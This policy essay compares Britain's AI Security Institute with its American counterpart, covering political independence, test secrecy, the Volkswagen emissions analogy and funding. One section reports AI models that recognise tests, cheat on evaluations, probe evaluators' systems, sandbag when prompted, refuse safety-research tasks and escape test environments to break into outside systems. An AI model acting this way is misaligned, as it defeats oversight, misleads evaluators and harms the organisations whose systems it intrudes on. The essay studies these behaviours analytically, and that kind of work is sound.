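AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the loss of Mythos 5.1 in a letter to a parliamentary committee and said that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Later that month, Politico reported that the US Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until the American government had tested them. An unnamed American official quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* said that the White House wanted to secure American systems first and had applied the same policy to every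 new frontier model. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg and that the White House did not immediately comment.

How much access AISI lost is uncertain. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) counted two refusals by Anthropic in a month, but the only missing model de Zoete acknowledged was Mythos 5.1. British ministers never confirmed a wider loss. Narayan's October announcement about testing the latest models is weak evidence that access returned, because it named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon and the White House had reportedly made its request to OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI's November report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which it tested before release, is better evidence. It shows that AISI regained access to OpenAI's models, but not whether it regained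 access to Anthropic's.

Narayan said conversations with the American government had made him confident that the tests would continue, The Indian Express reported, but he warned that a country relying on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed" about how long such access lasts. Prime Minister Burnham's backing may have helped, since he had met Trump in New York in September. A British law guaranteeing AISI's independence could not have restored its access, because the obstacle was a request from a foreign government to foreign companies.

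### The directors' letter to the prime minister

In late November AISI published an opinion about where AI is heading, which was new for it. The institute's two directors, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote to Burnham on 29 November in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". AI companies increasingly use their own models to build the next ones, and the directors thought that "recursive" self-improvement without human involvement had come much closer in recent months. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

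In the letter, the directors also warned that signs of recursive self-improvement may appear only after the process has started, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which summarises a report by Politico. If so, evaluators who test finished models one at a time could miss the most important change. The directors noted that AI companies and several other authorities had warned that the technology might already be crossing safety thresholds.

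By contrast, AISI's earlier overview of its work, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of 2025, described what it had measured. The government stressed at the time that the report was not meant to recommend policies. The time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safeguards, for example, rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Another laboratory could in principle repeat such a measurement, but nobody can yet check a forecast about losing control of AI. The directors were open about their uncertainty, which helps, but they were still acting more as advisers than as testers.

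Burnham read their conclusion to a committee of senior MPs on 30 November and asked AISI to publish the letter that afternoon. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Few technical bodies get such a rapid response, but the warning also supported a campaign the prime minister wanted to run. Its publication is therefore little evidence of what would happen if AISI's directors reached a conclusion he disliked.

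### What the two bodies have produced

Both evaluators have tested many models, so they differ mainly in what the public can see. AISI's total in the table below comes from an answer Narayan gave Parliament, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The totals aren't directly comparable because AISI's counts models and CAISI's counts evaluations, but CAISI was clearly active.

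| Output | AISI | CAISI, now CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Total testing | More than 30 models by October 2025 | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
| Reports on particular models since June 2026 | Several, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Reportedly halted |
| Weaknesses found in OpenAI's products in 2025 | More than a dozen, in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent | Two, in ChatGPT Agent |
| Vulnerabilities credited in the 2026 documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable | Multiple | None |

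The last row comes from Transformer, which compared the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic publish alongside their models. These documents are useful evidence because they record findings the developer accepted, whether or not the evaluator published a report. But the developers decide whom to credit, and they may leave out information that bears on national security. CAISI may have found flaws in 2026 that only the developer and the American government know about.

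### Money, staff and other explanations

AISI has roughly six to eight times CAISI's funding, depending on what one counts, and more than three times its staff, which could easily explain why it finds more weaknesses. Suppose the 2026 documents credit AISI with six vulnerabilities, CAISI has a third of AISI's staff, and each employee is equally likely to find one. CAISI would then find two on average, and if discoveries are independent, the chance that it finds none is e⁻², or about 14%. If AISI were credited with 12, CAISI would average four, and the chance of none would fall to e⁻⁴, or about 2%. Real discoveries often come in groups, because one weakness leads testers to the next, so a zero is more likely than these figures suggest. CAISI's lack of credited findings is therefore only weak evidence that politics impaired its testing.

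A lack of resources explains the halt in publication much less well. CAISI was already small when it published its DeepSeek report, and its funding did not suddenly drop in June 2026. It had already done the tests, and publishing a report costs little compared with testing a model. A shortage of money would more plausibly have made reports shorter or less frequent than stopped them.

The reports stopped while Fall was still in office, so the vacancy can't have caused the halt, even though an acting director may be reluctant to approve a controversial report. Losing directors may have made the centre less able to resist the halt.

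The two governments also have different stakes in the results, and Edwards and Waverman's telephone study suggests that such stakes matter. The United States is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and its government wants them to beat their Chinese rivals. Britain has no major developer of its own, so a damaging report does ministers less harm, though they want American companies to invest and to keep sharing models. If the halt was meant to protect American companies, CAISI would probably keep publishing reports about Chinese models. The press accounts don't make clear whether the halt covers those reports.

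A simpler explanation is that the two leaders want different things. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, while Burnham is campaigning for an international agreement on safety, as the Associated Press reports in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). AISI's warnings help Burnham make his case, and similar warnings from CAISSI would undermine Trump's. This would explain why two bodies with equally weak legal protection behave so differently. AISI has published its work under three prime ministers from two parties, so its openness doesn't depend on Burnham alone, but all three wanted Britain to be known for AI safety or security.

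### Closer to the head of government

Both evaluators moved closer to the head of government within a few months of each other in 2026. One interpretation is that this gives them influence and resources. CAISI's experience with the export controls supports this, because the testers, unlike the people who decided, were not close to the president. The White House official's complaint about coordination also supports it. In Britain, Burnham acted on the directors' letter within a day. But AISI had influence before the move. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was advising the previous prime minister, and its April test of Mythos led to the government's letter to businesses while AISI still belonged to the technology ministry.

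The other interpretation is that a body close to a political leader will find it harder to publish results the leader dislikes. The American chronology is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. The halt in June came months before the reported plan to move officials, so the move can't have caused it. But if Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months before October, they had a say in its work by about April, when the White House removed Burns. White House control would then have preceded the halt. This sequence rests on one anonymous official's account, and nobody has said publicly who ordered the halt.

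In Britain there is no sign so far that the move has silenced AISI. Since July it has published findings that were unwelcome to OpenAI, including a finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks. But those findings embarrassed a foreign company, not the Cabinet Office. A harder case would be a serious flaw in an AI product that the Cabinet Office was already introducing across the civil service. The prime minister would hear about it sooner than under the old arrangement and could order departments to stop using the product. He would also have more reason to want the report delayed, and no law would prevent him from asking for a delay.

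## Testing a subject that can adapt to the test

An evaluator free from political pressure can still reach wrong findings, because developers, AI models and attackers can all adjust to what it does. It therefore has to keep some of its criteria secret, which makes it harder for the public to check whether it is doing its job.

### Developers, models and attackers

Developers benefit from a good result, and they decide which version of a model testers get and what testers learn about it. According to The Star, AISI's researchers don't learn how companies train their leading models. A developer that knows the questions in advance can train its model on similar ones, which improves the score more than it improves the model. The leading models run on their developers' servers, so a developer may also be able to see the questions as testers send them.

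A model may also behave differently when it detects signs of a test, even if nobody intended this. If its training exercises look artificial, it may learn to behave best in situations that look artificial.

Attackers can learn from whatever an evaluator publishes. In May 2026 The Star carried a New York Times report that AISI staff had gotten a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. The newspaper agreed not to name the chatbot, so readers learned that its safeguards had failed but not whether it was one they used.

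### How Volkswagen passed its emissions tests

Volkswagen's diesel cars show how a product can pass a test without meeting the standard behind it. To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the model meets pollution limits. The usual test was public, and it ran the car on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed sequence of speeds.

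Volkswagen's software could detect whether a car was being tested on rollers or driven on a road. Michael Horn, the company's American chief executive, gave a House committee one example of the difference in October 2015 (U.S. Congress, 2016). A driver on the road keeps turning the steering wheel, but on rollers the wheel doesn't move. The software turned the emission controls fully on only during a test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. About 590,000 cars in the United States were affected, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

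The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), the research group behind the tests that exposed the cars, wanted to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could be clean, using models sold under America's stricter limits. This account comes from a timeline by CAFEE (2019), the engine research centre at West Virginia University, which the ICCT hired to test three cars. Slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the award at about $69,000. Since the ICCT was hoping for good results rather than looking for fraud, the bad ones are more credible.

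Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted diesel cars with portable instruments and drove them on motorways, in cities and up a mountain (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). Two of the cars also went through the standard test at the California regulator's laboratory. WVU Today later identified those two as Volkswagens (*WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*, 2015).

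| Car | Standard laboratory test (limit about 0.04 g/km) | Five road routes |
|---|---|---|
| A, Volkswagen | 0.022 g/km | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B, Volkswagen | 0.016 g/km | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C, another manufacturer | No result given | Within the limit, except about 10 times over it on the mountain route |

The comparison mattered more than either test alone, because the laboratory results showed that the emission controls could work, and the cars reported no faults that would explain why they failed on the road. Road testing under only one set of conditions could also have missed the problem. Car B averaged six times the limit on a trip of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State, but it met the limit when cruising at a steady speed on flat motorway.

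Thompson and colleagues accused nobody of cheating and limited their conclusions to the three cars. Regulators didn't get an admission for another 16 months. In December 2014 Volkswagen proposed a software fix and began a voluntary recall. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) tested the repaired cars in the laboratory and on the road, and shared its results with the company in July 2015. Horn told Congress that he learned that month that Volkswagen couldn't get its 2016 diesels certified. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* recounts that Volkswagen admitted what it had done in September, after CARB and the EPA demanded an explanation. In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

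The university could find the discrepancy because it had no stake in the cars and measured them in a new way, but it could not make Volkswagen explain it. The regulators could, because the company needed their certificates. They also retested the cars instead of accepting that the fix had worked. AISI and its American counterpart can do the university's part, but not the regulators'.

The EPA has no duty to promote cars, but that independence was not enough for it to catch Volkswagen's diesel fraud early, and it certified the cars for years. Chris Grundler, a senior EPA official, said the agency had let European regulators take the lead on diesel road emissions because half of Europe's cars were diesels, according to the Associated Press's *EPA to change diesel tests to thwart VW-like cheating* (2015).

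### Why Europe's authorities did not look

In the European Union, a manufacturer could choose which national authority to ask for approval, and that approval was valid in every member state. The European Parliament's *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (2017) found that the European Commission and national authorities had known since at least 2004–05 that diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. American regulators had also caught manufacturers in the 1990s using defeat devices, the legal term for software that weakens emission controls outside test conditions. Yet no European authority had searched for one before September 2015. They approved cars using the standard test alone, although the law allowed other tests. Manufacturers chose the testing firms, which often worked in the manufacturers' own laboratories and risked losing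 customers if they ran extra tests.

In April 2012 scientists at the Commission's research centre found that one diesel car met the emissions limits only when the air temperature was between 20 and 30°C. An official in the Commission's industry department replied that this was "a clear case of 'hard' cycle beating", meaning that the manufacturer had designed the car to beat the test. Nobody followed up the email, and the department's leaders told the inquiry that they had never heard about it. Although the scientists were free to measure emissions, the industry department decided what to do about their findings.

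Governments of countries with car industries also resisted better tests. Italy, Spain, France, Slovakia, Romania and Hungary delayed the first set of rules on road testing by preventing a majority for it. Many governments, including Britain's, then pushed for a looser limit than the Commission had proposed. The agreed rules allowed new cars to emit up to 168 mg of nitrogen oxides per kilometre on the road, 2.1 times the legal limit of 80 mg. The inquiry found that some governments took one position in public and another in the committee that decided on the rules.

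This supports the argument that a competing objective can weaken a test, but it doesn't explain as well why nobody looked for cheating. Luxembourg has no major car manufacturer, but its authority, like those of Germany, France and Italy, had evidence that manufacturers were designing cars for the test and did not act on it. Authorities also competed for manufacturers' business, so a strict authority risked losing work whether or not its country made cars.

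After the Volkswagen scandal, the German authority alleged that some Fiat Chrysler models contained a defeat device. The Italian authority, which had approved them, disagreed. By early 2017, no authority had found an illegal device in a vehicle it had approved itself, apart from the Volkswagens already exposed. Authorities may have been protecting national companies or their own reputations. They may also have been acting in good faith, because the law let manufacturers reduce emission controls to protect the engine, and experts disagreed about how far this exception went. Even so, the ICCT later reviewed government tests of older European diesels and found suspicious emissions in 85% of the tests on one generation of cars.

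The law had a clear purpose, since it required cars to meet the limits in "normal use". But governments and manufacturers came to treat the laboratory test as the only requirement. The test was more exact than the law's purpose and displaced it. Any AI evaluator that publishes a precise test and never varies it runs the same risk.

### When to announce what will be tested

A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA warned manufacturers in a letter that it might run extra tests on any car, under any conditions it could reasonably expect in normal driving (Bunker, 2015, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*). The letter gave the purpose and legal basis of these tests but not the conditions. Grundler told reporters that manufacturers "don't need to know" them (Cook, 2015, *EPA Expands Emissions Testing Procedures Amid VW Scandal*).

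Keeping its conditions secret makes a test harder to beat, but outsiders have to trust the agency to choose strict and fair conditions. An AI evaluator under pressure from its parent department could use that secrecy to hide an easy test for a domestic company or an unfair one for a foreign rival.

Economists have studied when secrecy does more good than harm. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) extends Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of an agent with two tasks to a case where only the agent knows which one is easier. If the employer publishes how much each task counts, the agent puts too much effort into the easier one. The employer can instead choose at random which task will count more, and keep the choice hidden until the work is done. An agent who dislikes risk then works on both, because neglecting either could lower their pay.

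Secrecy's drawback is that the agent bears more risk and wants more pay for it. It is therefore worse than openness if the agent has no private knowledge, barely minds risk, or works for an employer who cares little about balance. Secrecy works best when the agent strongly dislikes risk and the employer can measure performance accurately. AI safety meets some of the conditions that favor secrecy, since developers know more than testers about which dangers are easy to fix, and strong protection against cyberattacks doesn't make up for weak protection against biological weapons. But AI tests are often noisy, which weakens the case for secrecy.

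Resources matter as well. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares exams to police patrols on a road. Lazear concludes that if police are numerous or fines are high, it is better to hide the patrols' locations, because drivers will then obey the law everywhere. If the threat is too weak for that, announcing the locations at least makes drivers slow down there.

Suppose an AI model has ten areas of risk, and the evaluator has time to test three. Failing a test costs the developer £10 million in lost sales. If the evaluator announces the three areas, the developer fixes those, provided each fix costs less than £10 million, and ignores the other seven. If the evaluator keeps its choice secret, each area has a 30% chance of being tested, so leaving it unfixed costs £3 million on average. A developer that cares only about average costs will fix all ten areas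 if each fix costs less than £3 million, and none if each costs more. Testing six areas instead of three would raise that limit to £6 million.

| Cost of each fix | Areas fixed: 3 tests, announced | 3 tests, secret | 6 tests, announced | 6 tests, secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £2 million | 3 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| £5 million | 3 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| £8 million | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Secret tests can thus achieve much more than announced ones, but they can also achieve nothing. A small evaluator whose findings have little effect may do better to announce what it will test. How much a developer loses by failing also depends on whether the results are published. If bad results stay inside the government, as they reportedly now do in the United States, the developer loses few sales, so secret tests give it little reason to fix anything unless officials act on the results.

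### What to publish and what to keep secret

An evaluator can publish some of its criteria and keep the rest secret, just as students know an exam's syllabus and pass mark beforehand but not its questions. It could publish its purpose, risk thresholds and procedure, and keep its test questions and any dangerous details secret. An outside reviewer with security clearance could check the secret part. The AI Security Institute already publishes some of its procedure, and in June 2026 it released parts of the software behind its evaluations.

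This division is hard to apply to a test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, because almost everything about the test seems too dangerous to publish.

| Part of the evaluation | Biological-weapons example | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To learn whether the model helps people without training to make a weapon | Everyone |
| Threshold | How much better people with the model may do than people without it | Everyone |
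| Procedure | Number of participants, time allowed, whether safeguards were on, how experts marked the answers | Everyone |
| Questions and marking scheme | The specific tasks and correct answers | Evaluator and reviewer |
| Transcripts | What the model told participants | Evaluator and reviewer, and the developer where it needs them for a fix |
| Result | Whether the model passed the threshold | Everyone, after a limited delay |

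The public rows would not help anyone build a weapon, but they would let outsiders see whether the evaluator had used a looser threshold for one company than for another. With them, readers of the anthrax demonstration would also have known how much help counts as too much, and would eventually have learned which product had failed.

Handling the result is the hardest part, because naming a model with weak safeguards tells attackers which one to use. The evaluator should first give the developer time to fix the safeguards, and should publish the deadline so that the delay doesn't become permanent. This doesn't work for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded. In that case, the evaluator has to judge whether a warning would help defenders more than attackers.

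The reviewer could pick some of the secret questions at random, check that they fit the published purpose, rerun part of the test and publish a short verdict. But few people have both the biological knowledge and the security clearance, and many of those who do have probably worked for the same government. The reviewer also can't settle whether the threshold is sensible. Politicians can debate that only if the threshold is public.

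### Models that detect tests or cheat on them

Keeping test questions secret makes it harder for a developer to prepare for them, but it doesn't stop a model from recognising that it is being tested. In its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes wrote that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to recognising tests, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some of them. Its good behaviour may therefore have depended partly on recognising that it was being tested.

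There is more evidence on cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reported that all five models tried to break the rules of its cybersecurity tests without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a cheating rate of 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability, which suggests that the details of training matter. The rates are lower bounds because the AI model AISI used to detect cheating may have missed some.

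When AISI asked the models about what they had done, they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either. In one case, AISI had set up a task wrongly, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

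Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is. For an evaluator of dangerous abilities, underestimating a model is the worse error. By late 2025, AISI had found that models could sometimes underperform strategically when prompted to, but had found no evidence that they did so spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). This is only mildly reassuring, since a model that hid an ability well would leave little evidence.

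In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) looked for another kind of hidden behaviour by testing whether models working as coding assistants inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage, but some models often refused to do the work. A refusal is safer than sabotage, but it doesn't show testers what the model would have done if it had accepted.

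Rost argues that disclosure cannot solve this problem. A court can understand a simple sentencing program once its owner reveals how it works, but full access to an advanced model's parameters and training records doesn't show whether the model will behave the same way after a test. Similarly, experts told the European inquiry that car engine software was too complex to search routinely for defeat devices, and that it was more practical to vary the test and look for odd results.

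When regulators demanded an explanation from Volkswagen, the company could give one because its engineers had written the software, but an AI developer may not know why its model behaves differently in a test. A legal duty to explain would therefore achieve less with AI than it did with cars, and evaluators will have to rely more on their own measurements.

### What an evaluator needs

These measurements require deep access. AISI could not include GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in its analysis of models' reasoning about cheating because it lacked full access to that reasoning. Evaluators also need to test the product that customers use. American regulators borrow cars from private owners to check whether emissions stay low in everyday use. An AI evaluator could likewise open ordinary customer accounts, so the developer would not know which conversations were tests. It would still need special access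 to learn what the model can do without its safeguards.

Testers also need many runs to catch rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1% of runs. The chance that 300 independent runs all miss it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the model detects the test in nine runs out of ten and then behaves well, the dangerous behaviour appears in only 0.1% of runs. The chance of missing it in 300 runs rises to 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%, and the testers would need about 3,000 runs to bring it back down to 5%. More realistic tests would reduce the number of runs needed, because the model would detect the test less often.

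Realistic tests can be dangerous. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models (Mondaq, 2026). Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's account suggests that the models had internet access because of a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner. An evaluator therefore needs secure laboratories as well as convincing simulations.

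Testing a model that can adapt to the test also takes time, because evaluators have to check for cheating. Cheating significantly affected an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent evaluator. AISI's staff read the records of its published capability tests to make sure that cheating has not inflated the results. AISI says these checks slow its work, and that faster releases may leave outside testers too little time for them. A government that wants results before launch day may therefore get results that nobody has properly checked.

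Security agencies can supply things evaluators lack, such as secure buildings and cleared staff. AISI has recruited from British intelligence, and its interim director in May 2026, Adam Beaumont, had been a senior AI official at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. These ties also bring a habit of secrecy. AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. Some of this secrecy is necessary, but if testers find a software flaw that would be useful for spying, an intelligence agency may want to keep it secret while the developer and the public would want it fixed. The evaluator, not the agency, should therefore decide what to withhold, and the outside reviewer should be able to see its reasons.

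## Who pays the evaluator

Repeated runs, secure laboratories and checks for cheating all cost money, and whoever provides it can threaten to stop. This threat is more useful to a funder who often decides whether to keep paying, or who can make payment depend on the result.

| Source of money | Who gains leverage | How |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly appropriation | Legislators, and the ministers who propose the budget | They can cut it within months of an unwelcome report |
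| Multi-year settlement | The parent department | It can move the money to other programmes before the settlement ends |
| Fees from each firm tested | The firm, if it can refuse the test or choose its tester | It can take its business elsewhere |
| Pooled levy on all firms | The industry as a whole | It can lobby for a lower rate |
| Philanthropy | The donor | It can choose the topics and decline to renew the grant |

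A multi-year settlement protects a department from the Treasury better than it protects an evaluator from the department. When DSIT (2025), the former technology ministry, published its research budgets up to 2030, it called the figures a guide and kept the right to take money from work that was not delivering what it expected.

Under a levy, no company's payment depends on its own result. But a levy works best when many firms pay it. If three AI developers each paid a third of it, the evaluator would have to worry about losing any one of them. Donors can bias an evaluator in either direction, since a donor who fears AI may prefer alarming results and a donor who owns shares in AI companies may prefer reassuring ones.

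### Auditors paid from a common pool

The best evidence on how payment affects testers comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute have had to send the state regulator a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost about 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

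Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the regulator's help. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, 240 plants stayed in the old system, while 233 plants, chosen at random, joined a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
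- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked some plants in the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, an air pollutant, but the re-checks found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

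| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once and reported more honestly in the new one, so the improvement can't be due to better auditors.

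About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues connect this to the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The size of the effect also depends on a few extreme readings in the old system, and capping them lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

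The experiment can't show which of the four changes produced the results, because every plant in the new system got all of them. The sample was too small to test each one separately, and some would probably fail alone. A well-paid auditor could still take a bribe if nobody re-checked the readings, and an auditor the plant had chosen would still profit from a reputation for leniency. Some evidence suggests that two of the changes mattered. Reported pollution in the new system jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, and auditors in the old system became more accurate after a recent re-check. But the researchers did not randomise either comparison, so this evidence is weaker than the main result.

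The experiment also did not test a levy, because the researchers had raised the money in the pool themselves. In a policy report on the experiment, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), they proposed charging the plants and estimated the extra cost of proper audits and re-checks at about $580 per plant per year. Plants that had to pay might have lobbied to shrink the pool.

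The policy report also has preliminary results from a parallel experiment that raised government inspections from 1.4 to 3.1 per plant per year. The regulator cited more plants for violations, but pollution did not fall significantly. Paying for more tests may achieve little if the results rarely lead to penalties.

This limits what a pool could do for AI. The Gujarat regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment, whereas AISI and CAISI can't penalise anyone. Developers could also still choose their testers under a pool by withholding models from some of them, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

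### Fees at the drug and nuclear regulators

Until 1992 taxpayers alone paid for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review new medicines. Drug companies now pay fees, which made up 69% of the FDA's budget for human drugs in 2024, according to *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*. A company pays for the review whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so the fee doesn't buy a particular decision.

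The industry as a whole has more leverage, because Congress has to renew the fees every five years. *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021* describes how the FDA and the companies negotiate in private before each renewal over how to use the money. Patients' groups and other members of the public get separate meetings. The FDA then sends Congress a letter with the commitments it has agreed on with the industry. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review for emergency physicians, adds that the fees give Congress less reason to fund the agency, which makes the next negotiation harder to abandon.

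The FDA's commitments include deciding on 90% of ordinary applications within ten months and on priority drugs within six. A 2008 study in the New England Journal of Medicine found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported that the FDA disputed this. The deadlines may not be the cause, since drugs still under review near a deadline may be the difficult cases, which would be riskier anyway. Even if the deadlines are the cause, the finding is evidence against deadlines more than against fees, since a legislature could impose the same deadlines on a taxpayer-funded agency.

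Fees did speed up approvals and add capacity. The median approval time fell from 29 months in 1987 to 17 months within two years of the change. Speed matters for safety too, because patients can die waiting for a good drug as well as from taking a bad one. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* reports that in one recent round the FDA also promised to hire more than 200 reviewers and other staff. The paper treats fees as a substitute for public money that politicians are unwilling to provide. An AI evaluator without enough time to check its results could argue for fees on the same grounds. The danger is that developers would ask for guaranteed deadlines in return.

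Since the early 1990s, the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, has had to recover most of its budget from the industry through hourly charges for reviews and annual fees from licence holders. But Congress sets the budget first, and the NRC then calculates the fees. Companies have no equivalent of the FDA negotiation, although they can lobby Congress, which capped the annual fees for operating reactors in 2019.

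Hourly charges have their own drawback, because a slow review costs the applicant more and brings the regulator more money. President Trump's May 2025 order told the NRC to enforce its new licensing deadlines by capping the hourly fees it can recover. The agency then bears the cost if a review runs over, which gives it a financial reason to stop asking questions. But fees can't explain all the NRC's past deference to industry, because taxpayers still paid for most of its work at the time of the Three Mile Island accident.

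AISI and CAISI would need new legal powers to charge fees like these. A fee would also give developers another reason to refuse testing while it is voluntary.

### What the British and American evaluators have to spend

Britain's June 2025 Spending Review gave AISI £240 million, as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported. According to DSIT's figures, AISI will get £60 million a year for the four financial years from April 2026, down from £66 million in 2025–26. DSIT meant this to maintain AISI's current operations, but a flat budget buys less each year as prices rise.

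In October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million for AISI, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If AISI spends it evenly over the three years from April 2027, its budget will rise to £100 million a year. The trade association techUK notes in *Budget Bytes* (2026) that it had asked for more AISI funding on the industry's behalf. The request is not very surprising, since AISI gives companies expert testing and can't block their products.

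The same package included £100 million for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, which will also get up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. Credits cost a company less than their face value, and the lab's job is to detect biological threats, not to judge the companies' models. But if the lab found that one of those models made such threats worse, it would have to report on a company that supplied much of its computing.

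CAISSI has far less money. Transformer reported in the summer of 2026 that the body had a $10 million appropriation and a $10 million loan spread over two years, or about $15 million for the year. The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal computer systems. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill before Congress, would raise CAISSI's funding to $20 million. Some members wanted more, but a procedural rule stopped them from exceeding a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. A draft of another bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million, but the appropriations committees would still have to provide the money.

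Press comparisons of the two evaluators' funding differ widely. Transformer wrote that AISI had almost six times the American centre's funding, while a Bloomberg column in Mint compared £66 million with $10 million, or almost nine times as much. The comparisons differ mainly in whether they count the loan. The table uses the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, where £120 million is $161 million.

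| AISI's yearly budget | Ratio to $10 million (appropriation only) | Ratio to $15 million (with half the loan) |
|---|---|---|
| £66 million, or $89 million (2025–26) | About 9 | About 6 |
| £60 million, or $81 million (2026–27) | About 8 | About 5 |

The ratios that include the loan better indicate what each body can do this year, while those that exclude it better indicate what each can count on later. The £240 million also appears in the column alongside the annual budget, but the two overlap, so adding them would count some money twice.

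Computing costs make the budget gap more important. AISI's median run on its Zero Energy network cost $168, so 12 attempts cost about $2,000, which either body can easily afford. But at that price, the roughly 3,000 runs needed to catch very rare behaviour would cost about $500,000. Ten such tests would take a third of CAISSI's $15 million but only about 6% of AISI's current budget. A small evaluator therefore has to test fewer models, accept a higher risk of missing rare behaviour, or ask developers for free computing, which the developers can withdraw.

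### Money that ends with the project

Extra funding for a year or two does not fully solve this problem. In their November 2026 paper, Adan and colleagues argue that project-based funding is a poor fit for independent evaluation. It can pay for a good study of one model, but companies keep updating their models, and an evaluator needs to repeat its tests and retain what its staff have learned.

All 12 African projects examined relied on time-limited resources. IrokoBench, a set of tests in African languages, used computing from five short-term sources, each of which required a separate application. None of the projects had all three of dedicated computing, a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years. Kenya's AI safety institute had the team and the mandate, but there is no public record of it having dedicated computing.

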